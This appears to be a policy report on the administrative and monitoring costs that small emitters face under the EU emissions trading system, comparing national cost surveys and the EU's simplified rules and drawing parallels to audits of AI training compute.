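# Administrative costs of emissions monitoring, simplified rules for small emitters, and how compute audits of AI developers could be scaled

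## Why small emitters pay more per tonne

An emissions trading system caps the total greenhouse gases that a group of companies may emit, divides the cap into allowances of one tonne each and lets the companies trade them. The European Union has run such a system, the EU ETS, since 2005. In 2024 it covered 8,704 installations (power stations, factories and other sites that regulators each treat as one unit), 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025).

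Nearly all companies covered by a carbon price have to measure their emissions, report them and pay an independent body to check the report, a process known as monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV). MRV is needed because a carbon price will not bring the cuts governments want if the figures are wrong or unchecked, according to *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (2026) by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian research organisation. A company's administrative cost is what it spends on MRV and regulators' fees, which economists class as a transaction cost. It excludes the price of allowances and the expense of cutting emissions.

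Much of the cost of monitoring emissions is about the same whether a site emits two thousand tonnes a year or two million. Small emitters therefore pay far more per tonne, and regulators have responded with lighter rules, opt-outs and size thresholds. The same problem now arises in AI policy, where some writers want to check how much computing power companies use to train AI models, using carbon markets as a template.

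### The yearly cycle

Before a site's emissions start to count, the operator (the company that runs the installation) writes a monitoring plan, which the national regulator approves as part of the site's emissions permit. The plan covers the fuels and materials that cause emissions, the meters and invoices that record them, the formulas, the calibration of instruments and the checks on the data. The European Commission compares it to a cook's recipe in *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025). The operator also opens an account in the Union Registry, an online ledger that holds allowances much as a bank account holds money. Operators do all this once and return to it only when something changes at the site.

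Monitoring then runs from 1 January to 31 December. For fossil fuels the usual method needs no instrument in the chimney. The operator multiplies four numbers, as the European Commission's *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022), a quick guide for operators, sets out:

emissions = fuel quantity × net calorific value × emission factor × oxidation factor

The calorific value is the energy in each tonne of fuel, the emission factor is the CO2 released per unit of energy, and the oxidation factor corrects for fuel that does not burn completely. A scale of "tiers" sets how precisely the operator must know each number. For example, tier 4 for fuel quantity allows an uncertainty of 1.5% either way. Sites that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must in principle reach the highest tiers. This can require better meters, as well as laboratory analysis of fuel samples where a smaller site may use standard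 values.

After the year ends, the operator sends an annual emissions report to an accredited verifier it has hired. The verifier studies the site and its monitoring plan, works out where errors are most likely, tests the data in detail and usually visits. The operator corrects any errors and submits the verified report to the regulator by 31 March. By 30 September it surrenders one allowance for each tonne emitted. An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays 100 euros per missing tonne, rising with inflation, and the authorities publish its name, according to the European Commission's page on the compliance cycle (updated July 2026).

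### Which costs grow with the site

Very little of the compliance process depends directly on how many tonnes an operator emits. Every operator needs an approved plan, a registry account, a report and a verifier.

Regulators' fees are the clearest example. Thirteen participating countries (counting Northern Ireland) charged for issuing a permit or approving a plan in 2024. The European Commission lists a single amount for each, such as about 19 euros in Poland, 500 in Finland and 9,301 in Northern Ireland. Denmark also levied an annual charge of 6,874 euros. If paid in full, that charge comes to 2.75 euros a tonne for a site emitting 2,500 tonnes and 1.4 cents a tonne for one emitting 500,000 (own calculation).

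A verifier's bill mostly does not depend on how much a site emits. *Article 9 Time allocation* (2020), the legal text as kept in UK law, requires verifiers to budget their hours by the complexity of the site and its monitoring plan, the size of error that would matter, the state of the operator's data and controls, and where the data are, but does not list tonnes emitted. *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2013), a European Commission guidance note on verifiers' time, gives the example of a large but simple gas-fired power station whose only data source may be twelve invoices. A much smaller factory that burns several fuels and copies its readings by hand between spreadsheets could easily take longer to verify.

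Size does affect costs indirectly, because big sites tend to have more fuels, meters and laboratory work. At sites emitting more than 500,000 tonnes a year, the verifier has to look for errors of 2% of reported emissions, rather than the 5% used for everyone else, so it checks more intensively. The European Commission estimates that a monitoring plan takes a few working days for a simple installation and up to several months for a complex one. Costs that rise strictly with each tonne are rarer, but *In or Out* (Betz, Sanderson and Ancev, 2009) describes one in Germany, where the emissions trading authority financed itself through a fee on each allowance it allocated.

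### The cost-per-tonne formula

A simple model captures most of this. Let F be the fixed annual cost in euros, E the site's annual emissions in tonnes and v the cost that comes with each additional tonne. The annual bill is F + vE, and dividing by E gives

cost per tonne = F/E + v

Suppose F is 8,000 euros and v is 0.02 euros. Both numbers are illustrative and come from no survey.

| Annual emissions (tonnes) | F/E (euros) | v (euros) | Cost per tonne (euros) | Annual bill (euros) |
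|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 3.20 | 0.02 | 3.22 | 8,050 |
| 25,000 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 8,500 |
| 500,000 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.036 | 18,000 |

The largest site emits 200 times as much as the smallest but pays only a little over twice as much in total, so the smallest pays about 90 times more per tonne. The fixed cost F equals the variable cost when emissions reach F/v, here 400,000 tonnes, and is the larger of the two at any site below that. Abolishing v altogether would save the 2,500-tonne site 50 euros a year, while halving F would save it 4,000. Relief for small emitters therefore has to come from the plan, the verification or the fees. The EU's lighter rules for small sites reduce the paperwork and precision that the plan requires.

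In practice, F also rises somewhat with size, because a second fuel or a stricter tier adds a block of work all at once. Cost per tonne still generally falls as emitters get larger. Betz and colleagues put yearly MRV costs at about 12,000 euros for emitters below 20,000 tonnes and 66,000 euros for those above 1.7 million tonnes. The cost is 5.5 times higher, while the upper size limit is 85 times the lower one (own calculation).

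### How unequal emitters are

This matters mainly because installations differ so much in size. Using the EU's public log of verified emissions, Betz and colleagues found that half of the installations in the EU ETS produced less than 1.4% of its emissions in 2005. They attribute this to the entry rule, which brings in any site that burns fuel if its equipment has a rated thermal input above 20 megawatts, counting reserve boilers that seldom run. As a result, the system took in hospitals and prisons as well as steel mills.

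Most installations were still small emitters in 2024. Of the 8,704 installations, 6,186 (71%) emitted under 50,000 tonnes, and 4,872 of these were low-emission installations, below 25,000 tonnes. Only 567 emitted more than 500,000 tonnes. If every low-emission installation had emitted 25,000 tonnes, together they would have produced about 122 million tonnes, or 12% of the 1,033 million that all installations reported, although they make up 56% of the sites (own calculation). Their true share must be well below that ceiling, which is approximate because regulators classify sites by average emissions over several years.

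The typical regulated site is small and has a high administrative cost per tonne, although nearly all emissions come from larger sites where that cost is low. Betz and colleagues argue that a regulator should include an installation in emissions trading only if the benefit exceeds the full cost, including administration. They modelled 24 representative installations, four sizes in each of six industries, and compared trading for all of them with a mix in which some traded and the rest had to meet an emissions standard. With a target of cutting emissions by 3% a year, the cheapest mix included only 3 of the 24 in trading and cost 13.5% less in total than including them all. With a 10% target, the cheapest mix included 14 and the saving fell to 0.9%, because trading is worth more when cuts are deep.

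These percentages should be treated with some caution, because the estimates of what it costs to cut emissions came from two 2001 studies and the administrative costs came partly from interviews. The cost assumptions are more useful. Betz and colleagues assumed that a small emitter outside the trading system would still spend 12,000 euros a year on MRV, because someone must still check that it meets the standard. Its total regulatory cost, including the government's share, falls only from 21,000 euros to 14,000. On these assumptions, removing a small site from the trading system doesn't reduce its MRV costs unless the regulator also simplifies monitoring.

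They doubted that much was left to simplify. They argued that companies already have every reason to comply as cheaply as they can, and that simplifying further might compromise the data or let underreporting through. The warning about data and underreporting is fair. The argument about incentives is weaker, because a company can shop around for a verifier but cannot skip an uncertainty assessment that the rules require.

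### From tonnes to training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. This total differs from operations per second, which measure a chip's speed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion. A compute audit is an independent check of the training compute a developer reports.

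Compute audits could borrow from emissions MRV because in both cases a company reports a quantity that outsiders cannot easily see. Developers disclose little. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, noted that among the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shared detailed information about its training methods or its use of compute. But data centres already meter, log and bill their computing, as Christoph (2026) points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which proposes tradable compute permits backed by random audits. He compares checking compute to measuring carbon at the smokestack, but the usual EU method of multiplying fuel by standard factors is a closer match, since a compute auditor would also work from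 records. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate compute, one based on the hardware (the chips and how long they ran) and the other on the model's parameters, and an auditor could check one estimate against the other.

Verifiers can also check a power station's figures against outside records, such as a gas company's invoices. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes a similar role for cloud companies, which rent out computing power and could confirm how much a customer used. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no cloud company to confirm its usage.

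Two parties can honestly report different figures for the same activity if they haven't agreed on what to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run declared at 10^25 FLOP, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Under the EU ETS, the operator and regulator deal with this kind of problem by agreeing on the method in a monitoring plan before the year begins.

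Concern about the cost of compute accounting predates the comparison with carbon emissions. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) described standardised compute accounting as a possible basis for audits. It declined to recommend comprehensive reporting for everyone, noting that the accounting has costs and that nobody yet knew how to judge its success.

The comparison with carbon also has limits, because a tonne of CO2 causes the same warming whatever its source, whereas the same number of FLOP can produce a dangerous model or a harmless one. Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, and warns that developers might split their training runs to stay below a threshold. Betz and colleagues similarly worried that companies could build several small plants instead of one large one.

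## What companies paid: Ireland, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands

Before the EU ETS began, Schleich and Betz (2004), in *EU Emissions Trading and Transaction Costs for Small and Medium-Sized Companies*, predicted that its administrative costs would burden small companies most. Researchers have since asked companies in Ireland, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands what they spend. The Irish, German and Swedish results all show small emitters paying far more per tonne than large ones. The amounts range from at most 1 euro a tonne for small emitters in Germany to an average of 54 euros in Sweden. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers counted and averaged.

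### Irish and German companies

Jaraitė, Convery and Di Maria (2010), in *Transaction costs for firms in the EU ETS*, measured what Irish firms spent during the scheme's pilot phase, from 2005 to 2007. They counted staff time, equipment, consultants and the cost of trading allowances. The largest firms, which produced over half the emissions, paid an average of 0.05 euros a tonne. Small firms paid about 40 times as much (own calculation), at 2.02 euros a tonne, or more than 18% of the allowance price at the time.

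Most of this money went on administration rather than trading. In an earlier version of the study, *Transaction costs of firms in the EU ETS*, Jaraite, Convery and Di Maria (2009) found that trading costs were not significant. Firms that didn't trade stayed out largely because they already had enough allowances or because the price was low, so lower brokerage fees would have done little for small firms.

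For Germany, Heindl (2012), in *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permits*, found average costs of up to 1 euro a tonne for small emitters, falling as annual emissions rose. His survey of German companies covered MRV, trading and the general cost of keeping informed. He then used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity changes with others, to see how the cost depends on emissions. Coria and Jaraitė (2015), in *Carbon Pricing*, the Swedish study, describe his equation as similar to their own:

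log(cost) = a + bE + cE² + dX + error

E is a company's annual emissions, and X stands for other characteristics, such as its sector, revenue and number of employees. The regression estimates the values of a, b, c and d that best fit the survey answers. If b and c are both zero, the cost does not depend on emissions. If b is positive and c is negative, the cost rises with emissions, but by a smaller percentage for each extra tonne. The regression includes X because large emitters also tend to have more staff and revenue, and without X the estimated effect of emissions could include the effect of a large workforce.

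Because an equation of this kind assumes the shape of the curve in advance, Heindl also used a nonparametric method, which estimates the shape from the data, and again found that costs do not rise in proportion to emissions. At 5,000 or 10,000 tonnes a year, doubling a company's emissions cuts its average cost by almost 50%. The average would fall by exactly half if the total cost stayed the same, so nearly all of the cost at this size must be fixed. The Swedish answers give almost the same result. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes raises a firm's EU ETS costs by about 4.1%, so its cost per tonne falls by 48% (own calculation).

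Heindl (2017), in *The Impact of Administrative Transaction Costs in the EU Emissions Trading System*, returned to the question with data that tracked the same German companies over time. He found that MRV costs depended on annual emissions among larger companies, which suggests that smaller ones pay close to a flat fee. Costs also varied by type of company, and average costs were far higher for companies with fewer than 250 employees and for those with low emissions.

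This is evidence for the model of a fixed cost plus a small cost per tonne, at least for small emitters. The evidence is weaker for large emitters, because any national survey includes few of them and they differ in ways that a handful of control variables can't fully capture.

### Swedish firms under two policies

Sweden has taxed CO2 since 1991 and has taken part in the EU ETS since 2005, and for years many firms had to comply with both. Comparing the two policies within these firms is a better test than the usual comparison of two sets of companies, which may differ in size, industry or how well they are run.

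Sweden taxes fuel according to its carbon content. Authorised warehouse keepers, which are firms licensed to produce, import or store fuel, pay the tax to the tax agency and add it to their prices. Some of these firms also burn fuel in their own plants, which brings them into the EU ETS. Firms in the ETS get their tax relief as a refund, so they still have to record and report the fuel.

In 2013, Coria and Jaraitė sent a questionnaire to all 379 firms that one or both policies covered in 2012, and 130 (34%) replied. Of those, 67 came under both. They asked firms to report separately for each policy how many working days staff spent on MRV, how much the firm paid for outside services and what it spent on equipment. The researchers dropped two firms that reported more than 500 working days and six that reported none, and some answers were incomplete, which left 59 firms for the direct comparison.

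A firm covered by both policies has the same managers, wages and plants under each, so any difference in cost must come from what the policies require. These firms spent an average of 51.4 working days a year on the EU ETS and 33.8 on the tax. Staff time and outside services together cost an average of 29,700 euros for the EU ETS and 13,700 euros for the tax, a ratio of 2.2 (own calculation). Equipment raised the totals to 34,100 and 16,700 euros.

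Spending on outside services explains most of the 16,000-euro gap. Subtracting the value of staff time leaves about 11,600 euros for these services under the EU ETS and 1,800 under the tax, a difference equal to roughly three-fifths of the gap (own calculation). EU ETS firms must hire an accredited verifier every year, whereas the Swedish tax agency checks the warehouse keepers itself through random audits and visits. Firms put verification at 31% of their EU ETS costs and 12% of their tax costs. The tax costs them less overall, even though they report monthly under it and only once a year under the EU ETS.

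Part of that saving is a cost shifted from firms to the tax agency, which pays its own auditors. The total cost may well still be lower, because random audits reach fewer firms each year than compulsory verification does. The Swedish figures cover only what the firms spent, so they can't settle this.

### Three different averages

Coria and Jaraitė sorted firms by their share of Sweden's verified emissions. A small emitter produced up to 0.1% of the total, or roughly 18,500 tonnes a year, and a large one produced more than 1%, or about 185,000 tonnes (own calculation). Under the EU ETS, small emitters spent an average of 19,100 euros on staff time and outside services, medium emitters 24,100 and large ones 49,700. The average cost per tonne was 54.10 euros for small emitters, 0.53 for medium ones and 0.10 for large ones.

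The average of 54.10 euros a tonne should be read with caution because a few firms with high costs and almost no emissions pull it up. A firm with the average bill of 19,100 euros would pay that much per tonne only if it emitted about 350 tonnes, while a firm at the top of the small group with the same bill would pay about 1 euro a tonne (own calculation).

For the firms under both policies, the cost per tonne of the EU ETS depends heavily on the method of averaging:

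- Working out each firm's cost per tonne and taking the mean gives 16.50 euros.
- Taking the median, the firm in the middle of the ranking, gives 1.31 euros. The median for the tax is 0.26 euros.
- Dividing average cost by average emissions gives about 0.45 euros (own calculation), because large emitters dominate the tonnes.

In 2015 Coria and Jaraitė concluded from the means that MRV cost more than the price of carbon, which was then under 10 euros a tonne. That was true of some firms but not of the typical one. They later published the medians and acknowledged that the mean was uninformative here. The median within each size group would be the most useful figure for a regulator deciding how to treat small firms. The overall average per tonne is better for judging what the system costs the economy.

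### Charging fuel suppliers instead of emitters

The Swedish tax and the EU ETS also regulate at different points. The tax is "upstream", which means it applies to the firms that bring fuel to market, while the EU ETS is "downstream" and applies to the sites where the emissions occur. An emissions trading system could work upstream too, by requiring fuel suppliers to hold allowances for the carbon in what they sell. The cost gap therefore shows only that this upstream tax was cheaper for firms than this downstream trading system, not that taxes are generally cheaper to administer than trading.

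Upstream regulation also covers emitters who do no MRV themselves, an advantage that the cost per firm doesn't show. In 2012 Sweden had similar numbers of authorised warehouse keepers (223) and firms in the EU ETS (264), but the tax also covered fuel that the warehouse keepers sold to customers, who paid more for it and had no MRV to do. The Swedish cost-per-tonne figures for the tax count only emissions from the warehouse keepers' own combustion, so they overstate the cost per tonne for a firm that sells much of its fuel.

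The main weakness of upstream regulation is that emissions from raw materials, such as the CO2 that limestone releases in a cement kiln, can't be calculated from fuel sales. This hardly mattered in the Swedish sample, where 99% of the emissions of firms under both policies came from fuel, but it would matter in a country with more heavy industry. Heindl also recommends a move towards upstream regulation, arguing that it would probably make administration more efficient.

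For training compute, cloud companies are the nearest equivalent to fuel suppliers. Making them report instead of developers would spare small developers most of the work, but a developer with its own data centre would be both supplier and user, like the Swedish firms under both policies.

### The Dutch bill for 2024

The most recent and most detailed figures come from *Onderzoek regeldruk Europese emissiehandelssysteem* (2025), a study of the administrative burden of the EU ETS by the research firm Panteia for the Dutch climate ministry. Panteia estimated that administrative costs for operators of Dutch installations were 21.05 million euros in 2024, made up of 11.60 million in staff time and 9.45 million in outside spending.

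Panteia sent its survey to the contact person for each of the country's 326 installations. The 62 complete questionnaires it received covered 89 installations, or 27%, because some respondents were responsible for several sites. For each of 20 legal duties, respondents gave the hours their staff spent and the money they paid to outsiders. Panteia left out a very small number of extreme answers, valued each hour at 65 euros and multiplied the average for each duty by the number of installations that had it.

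The total comes to about 64,600 euros per installation, of which 35,600 is staff time and 29,000 outside spending (own calculation). Measuring emissions was the largest item, at 4.87 million euros nationally. It took 111 hours of staff time and 7,750 euros of outside spending per installation. Verifying the annual report came next, at 2.52 million euros nationally, with 24 hours of staff time and 6,178 euros of outside spending per installation. Surrendering the allowances took four hours.

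However, 6.08 million of the 21 million euros, or 29%, covered duties that are not part of MRV in the sense used here. Many installations receive some of their allowances free, and to get them their operators must apply, keep a second monitoring plan, report production each year and show that they have carried out energy-saving measures. The operators of eight very inefficient installations also had to write plans for becoming climate-neutral. Without these duties, the cost was about 45,900 euros per installation. The monitoring plan and changes to it, measurement, the emissions report and its verification alone cost 10.84 million euros, or about 33,300 euros per installation (own calculations).

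In 2024, operators of 272 installations applied for free allowances, which are normally allocated for five years at a time. The year may have been costly even without that work.

If Dutch installations matched the 2024 EU average of about 119,000 tonnes each, the full burden would be 54 cents a tonne and the narrower MRV figure 28 cents. Their average is probably higher, because they include refineries, power stations and a large steelworks. At an assumed national total of 60 million tonnes, the two figures fall to 35 and 18 cents (own calculations). Small sites will pay much more per tonne than these averages.

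### Why the results differ

| Study | Costs in | Respondents | Costs included | Cost per tonne (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaraitė and colleagues, Ireland | 2005–2007 | Irish firms in the EU ETS | Staff, equipment, consultants, trading | Largest firms 0.05; small firms 2.02 |
| Heindl, Germany | Published 2012 | German companies in the EU ETS | MRV, trading, information | Small emitters up to 1.00 |
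| Coria and Jaraitė, Sweden: EU ETS | 2012 | 130 of 379 firms, for both policies | Staff and outside services for MRV | Large 0.10; medium 0.53; small 54.10 (means) |
| Coria and Jaraitė, Sweden: CO2 tax | 2012 | As above | As above | Large 0.08; medium 0.24; small 26.50 (means) |
| Panteia, Netherlands | 2024 | 89 of 326 installations | All EU ETS duties, including free allocation | 0.35 to 0.54 on average (own estimate) |

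The figures in the table count different things, so they can't be used to rank the countries. The Irish and German figures include trading costs, and the Irish figure also includes some of the setup work, while the Swedish figures exclude both. Heindl's 2017 study excluded general overheads, such as office equipment and software, because it is hard to say what share of them belongs to MRV.

The Swedish costs are also reported per firm rather than per installation, and Swedish firms in the EU ETS had about three installations each. Their average EU ETS cost of 23,200 euros per firm is therefore roughly 7,400 euros per installation, compared with 33,300 for the most comparable set of Dutch duties (own calculations). Part of the gap is due to size, since the average Swedish installation emitted only about 22,000 tonnes (own calculation).

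Different hourly rates explain another part of the difference. Coria and Jaraitė valued staff time at an average wage of about 44 euros an hour, whereas the Dutch rate of 65 euros includes employers' contributions, overheads and 12 more years of wage growth. At the Swedish rate, the Dutch MRV figure would fall by about 5,000 euros per installation (own calculation). Most of the difference is still unexplained, and some of it may be error.

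Costs measured in a scheme's first years can be unusually high or low. Companies have to write plans, buy equipment and learn the rules, which raises costs. Yet surveys of Irish, German and British firms from the early years of the EU ETS put average MRV costs at only 4 to 8 cents a tonne, well below the Swedish medians. Coria and Jaraitė suggest that firms had not yet fully adapted, for example by hiring extra staff. The choice of average probably matters at least as much, since a figure that gives more weight to large emitters will be lower than a median across firms.

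All four studies share the weaknesses of surveys. Few companies keep timesheets for emissions reporting, so respondents mostly estimate the hours from memory. They must also decide which work they would have done anyway. Most of the Swedish firms monitored their fuel use or emissions every month, although the EU ETS requires a report once a year, and a company might well want monthly fuel figures even without a carbon price. Counting all of that time as MRV overstates what the rule costs.

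Non-response probably also biases the reported costs upward, because firms that find the rules burdensome have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about them. The Swedish researchers thought it very likely that their respondents had higher costs or cared more about costs. The Dutch respondents also knew that the study was looking for ways to lighten the rules. Panteia's scaling assumes that the other 237 installations resemble the 89 in its sample. The pattern by firm size is more reliable than any of the amounts, because small firms would have to exaggerate far more than large ones to produce a 40-fold difference.

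### Compared with the carbon price

Small Irish firms had administrative costs of 2.02 euros a tonne, more than 18% of the allowance price, which implies a price of about 11 euros. Allowances have since become several times more expensive. At an assumed price of 70 euros, the same cost would be about 3% of the price, or just under 6% if inflation had doubled the cost (own calculations). The Swedish EU ETS median of 1.31 euros would be about 2%. For most companies, administrative costs are therefore much smaller relative to the carbon price than when researchers first raised concerns about them.

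Companies that receive free allowances buy only what they are short of, so their administrative costs are sometimes better compared with the cost of that shortfall than with the price of an allowance. Schleich and Betz calculated that the three-quarters of German installations receiving fewer than 50,000 allowances a year would each be short by less than about 1,250 tonnes. At 10 euros a tonne, covering that shortfall would cost at most 12,500 euros (own calculation). Small Swedish emitters later reported spending 19,100 euros on MRV, so a small company could spend more on MRV than on allowances. At 70 euros a tonne, the same shortfall would cost up to 87,500 euros.

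Joas and Flachsland, in *The (Ir)relevance of Transaction Costs in Climate Policy Instrument Choice*, argue that these costs have received too much attention. They reviewed the published estimates, added what governments spend and used the higher figure wherever studies disagreed. For the German climate policies with fairly solid data, they estimated costs of 28 to 81 million euros a year, or 6 to 18 cents per regulated tonne in 2011, which was less than 2% of the allowance price at the time. They think governments should choose between climate policies mainly on effectiveness at cutting emissions, fairness and political feasibility.

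This convincingly answers Joas and Flachsland's question of whether a country should prefer one policy to another, but it helps little in deciding how to treat a hospital with a boiler. National totals per tonne mostly reflect large emitters, so a system can be cheap overall and still charge its smallest members too much for what they contribute. Joas and Flachsland themselves warn that cost per tonne can hide the mix of large and small companies in a scheme.

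### From a high cost per tonne to an exemption

Taken alone, some of these figures strongly support exempting small firms. According to Schleich and Betz, 139 of the 333 Dutch installations in 2004 (42%, own calculation) each emitted less than 25,000 tonnes a year, and together they produced under 1.5% of the emissions covered.

But a high cost per tonne only shows that regulating a firm is expensive. Like Betz and colleagues, Coria and Jaraitė compare that cost with the benefit of regulation and set the exemption threshold where the two are equal.

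Suppose a firm emits 5,000 tonnes and spends 19,100 euros a year on MRV, the Swedish average for small emitters. Allowances cost 70 euros, and the firm can cut some of its emissions for an average of 30 euros a tonne. Under a fixed cap, each tonne it cuts spares another company a cut costing about 70 euros, a net gain of 40. If the carbon price leads the firm to cut 5% of its emissions, the gain is 10,000 euros, and exempting it looks sensible. If it cuts 10%, the gain is 20,000 euros and slightly exceeds the cost. The cost per tonne is 3.82 euros in both cases. (The example is the author's own, and apart from the 19,100 euros its numbers are illustrative.)

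An exemption may also save less than the full administrative cost. If it saves only the 7,000 euros a year that Betz and colleagues assumed, even the 5% cut in the example would be enough to keep the firm in the scheme. The Dutch sites already had to monitor their emissions under a voluntary energy-efficiency agreement, so Schleich and Betz expected that excluding them would bring no real reduction in MRV costs if the European Commission applied its conditions strictly.

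How much small firms would cut their emissions is harder to establish. Schleich and Betz predicted that many would buy the allowances they lacked rather than look for ways to cut emissions, which would raise the price for everyone else. If so, including them achieves little. *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permits*, Heindl's 2012 paper, concludes instead that smaller emitters cut more than they would in an ideal market, and larger ones less, because transaction costs do not rise in proportion to emissions. Heindl expected these shifts to be small, which makes sense because most of a small firm's cost is fixed and stays the same if it cuts another tonne. A cost survey can't show which prediction is right, because it records what companies spend on administration and not what they would have emitted without a carbon price.

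An exemption can also leave the regulator unable to tell when a site grows past the threshold, if the site stops measuring. Some of Panteia's respondents suggested a compromise in which companies would submit only core figures, such as annual energy use. They also wanted lighter verification for sites with very low emissions, such as data centres that are in the system only because of their backup generators. A single annual energy figure would show whether a site was still small, although it would not be accurate enough for emissions trading.

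Losing information would matter more in a compute audit than in emissions monitoring. A carbon price can still cut emissions at a site whose figures are only approximate, but an audit that only checks a developer's compute statement has an effect only through the information it reveals. A developer just below a compute threshold could also move well above it with a single training run. The Irish, German and Swedish evidence therefore supports making checks cheaper for small developers more clearly than it supports exempting them entirely.

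## The EU's lighter rules for small installations and aircraft operators

A small installation can stay in the EU emissions trading system (EU ETS) under simpler rules that make monitoring cheaper, or its government can exclude it. Simpler rules are much more common than exclusion. In 2024, the EU ETS had 4,872 low-emission installations, while governments had excluded 621 sites. Aircraft operators have their own rules, and the smallest can go without a verifier because air traffic records replace their own measurements.

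### Simpler monitoring for sites under 25,000 tonnes

Article 47 of the Monitoring and Reporting Regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), sets the rules for low-emission installations. Under paragraph 2, a site qualifies if its verified emissions averaged less than 25,000 tonnes a year over the previous trading period. For the current period (2021 to 2030), the previous one is 2013 to 2020. A new site, or one that has changed too much for the old average to be useful, qualifies if a conservative estimate puts its emissions below 25,000 tonnes a year for the next five years.

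When operators count their emissions to see whether they qualify for the lighter rules, they leave out "zero-rated" carbon, which comes mainly from biomass that meets the EU's sustainability criteria. A big wood-fired heating plant can therefore qualify. But operators must include CO2 that they capture and send elsewhere, so a big coal plant can't qualify by capturing its emissions.

Paragraph 1 lets the regulator accept a simplified monitoring plan from a low-emission site. The plan can be a national template that already describes the usual procedures for handling and checking data. Plants where nitrous oxide counts towards emissions, such as those making nitric acid, can't use a simplified plan. Before approving one, the regulator has to assess the risk of errors itself or make the operator do it, so some of the cost that companies save falls on the regulator.

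The reliefs in paragraphs 3 to 7 apply without special permission:

| Duty | Ordinary installation | Low-emission installation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence sent with the monitoring plan (paragraph 3) | Proof that each significant fuel or material meets its accuracy level, plus a risk assessment | None |
| Response to the verifier's recommendations (paragraph 3) | An improvement report to the regulator | None |
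| Measuring fuel (paragraph 4) | Continual metering, or metered deliveries adjusted for changes in stock | Purchase records and estimated changes in stock |
| Uncertainty assessment (paragraphs 4 and 5) | Sent to the regulator, and covering stocks if storage can hold 5% or more of annual use | Not sent, and stocks left out |
| Accuracy (paragraph 6) | Tiers that rise with the size of the site, with proof needed to use a lower one | Tier 1, with no proof needed, unless better accuracy takes no extra effort |
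| Laboratory analysis (paragraph 7) | Normally an accredited laboratory | Any competent laboratory with evidence of quality assurance |

Under paragraph 8, an operator whose emissions pass 25,000 tonnes in any calendar year must tell the regulator without delay and submit a changed monitoring plan for approval. However, the regulator must let the operator keep simplified monitoring if it can show that it hasn't passed the limit in the past five years and won't do so again from the next year onwards. A hospital that emits 27,000 tonnes in one very cold year can therefore keep simplified monitoring, while a factory that has added a production line has to move to the ordinary rules. This is sensible because it prevents one unusual year from forcing a small company to buy new meters.

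Low-emission sites still have to write a report, pay a verifier and surrender allowances every year. But Article 47 reduces the cost of measuring emissions, which for Dutch operators was about twice the cost of verification. Verification should also become somewhat cheaper, since a verifier has less to check at a site that relies on invoices and standard values.

### How much accuracy the EU gives up

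Tier 1 allows an uncertainty of 7.5% in the quantity of fuel, five times the 1.5% allowed under tier 4. The loss of accuracy is small in tonnes. An error of 7.5% at a 10,000-tonne site is 750 tonnes, while an error of 1.5% at a 600,000-tonne site is 9,000 tonnes (own calculation).

Errors at many small sites also partly cancel out. If n sites each have an independent error of the same size, the likely error in their total is

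combined error = error at one site × √n

If each of the 4,872 low-emission installations emitted 25,000 tonnes and measured its fuel to within 7.5%, each could misstate its emissions by up to 1,875 tonnes. If these errors were independent, the combined error would be about 131,000 tonnes, or 0.1% of the installations' total emissions (own calculation).

That result holds only if the errors are independent. If a country's standard emission factor for a fuel were 2% too low, every site using it would underreport by 2%, and averaging across sites would not reduce the error. Regulators who simplify monitoring should therefore check the standard factors carefully and worry less about each site's meters.

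The regulation applies the same reasoning inside large installations. Operators can use conservative estimates for minor fuels and materials, without meeting any tier. Together, these must account for less than 1,000 tonnes a year or less than 2% of the site's emissions, whichever is greater, up to 20,000 tonnes. A steelworks emitting a million tonnes a year could estimate almost 20,000 tonnes of its emissions, nearly as much as the largest low-emission installation emits in total.

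### When a verifier can skip the visit

Verifiers normally have to visit an installation every year. The EU's verification regulation (Implementing Regulation 2018/2067) allows them to skip the visit if their risk analysis supports it, they can get all the relevant data remotely, and the site meets one of several sets of conditions. Most of these conditions cover very simple sites, such as one that burns only natural gas, measures it with the meter used for billing and applies standard factors. Others cover unmanned sites that send their readings elsewhere and hard-to-reach sites, such as offshore platforms.

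The regulator must approve a verifier's decision to skip a site visit, except for low-emission installations, where the verifier can decide alone. The verifier must still visit in its first year with an operator, after significant changes to the monitoring plan, and whenever it has not visited in the previous two years. A stable small site that keeps the same verifier therefore needs a visit about once every three years. Skipping visits saves travel and some of the verifier's time, but the verifier still has to test the data.

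National authorities provide a second check, though its depth varies widely. In 2024, 18 countries carried out their own inspections at installations, according to the European Commission. The Dutch authorities analysed every emissions report in detail, the German authorities 27% and the Swedish authorities 5%. Where few reports get a detailed review, skipping site visits could leave errors at a small site unnoticed for a couple of years.

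### The unreasonable-costs test

An installation of any size can refuse an improvement in monitoring that costs more than it is worth. Article 18 of the Monitoring and Reporting Regulation turns this into a calculation. The operator estimates the annual cost, spreading the price of equipment over its useful life, and the regulator compares it with

benefit = improvement factor × 80 euros

The 80 euros is a fixed reference price for an allowance. If the improvement would move the fuel measurement up to a higher tier, the improvement factor is

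(current uncertainty − uncertainty allowed by the higher tier) × average annual emissions from that fuel

The average covers the three most recent years. For improvements with no directly measurable effect on the uncertainty, such as more frequent calibration or better data controls, the factor is 1% of average annual emissions from the fuels concerned.

Suppose a site emitting 5,000 tonnes a year could calibrate its gas meter more often for an extra 5,000 euros a year. The improvement factor is 1% of 5,000 tonnes, or 50 tonnes, and the benefit is 4,000 euros. The cost is higher, so the regulator can't insist on it.

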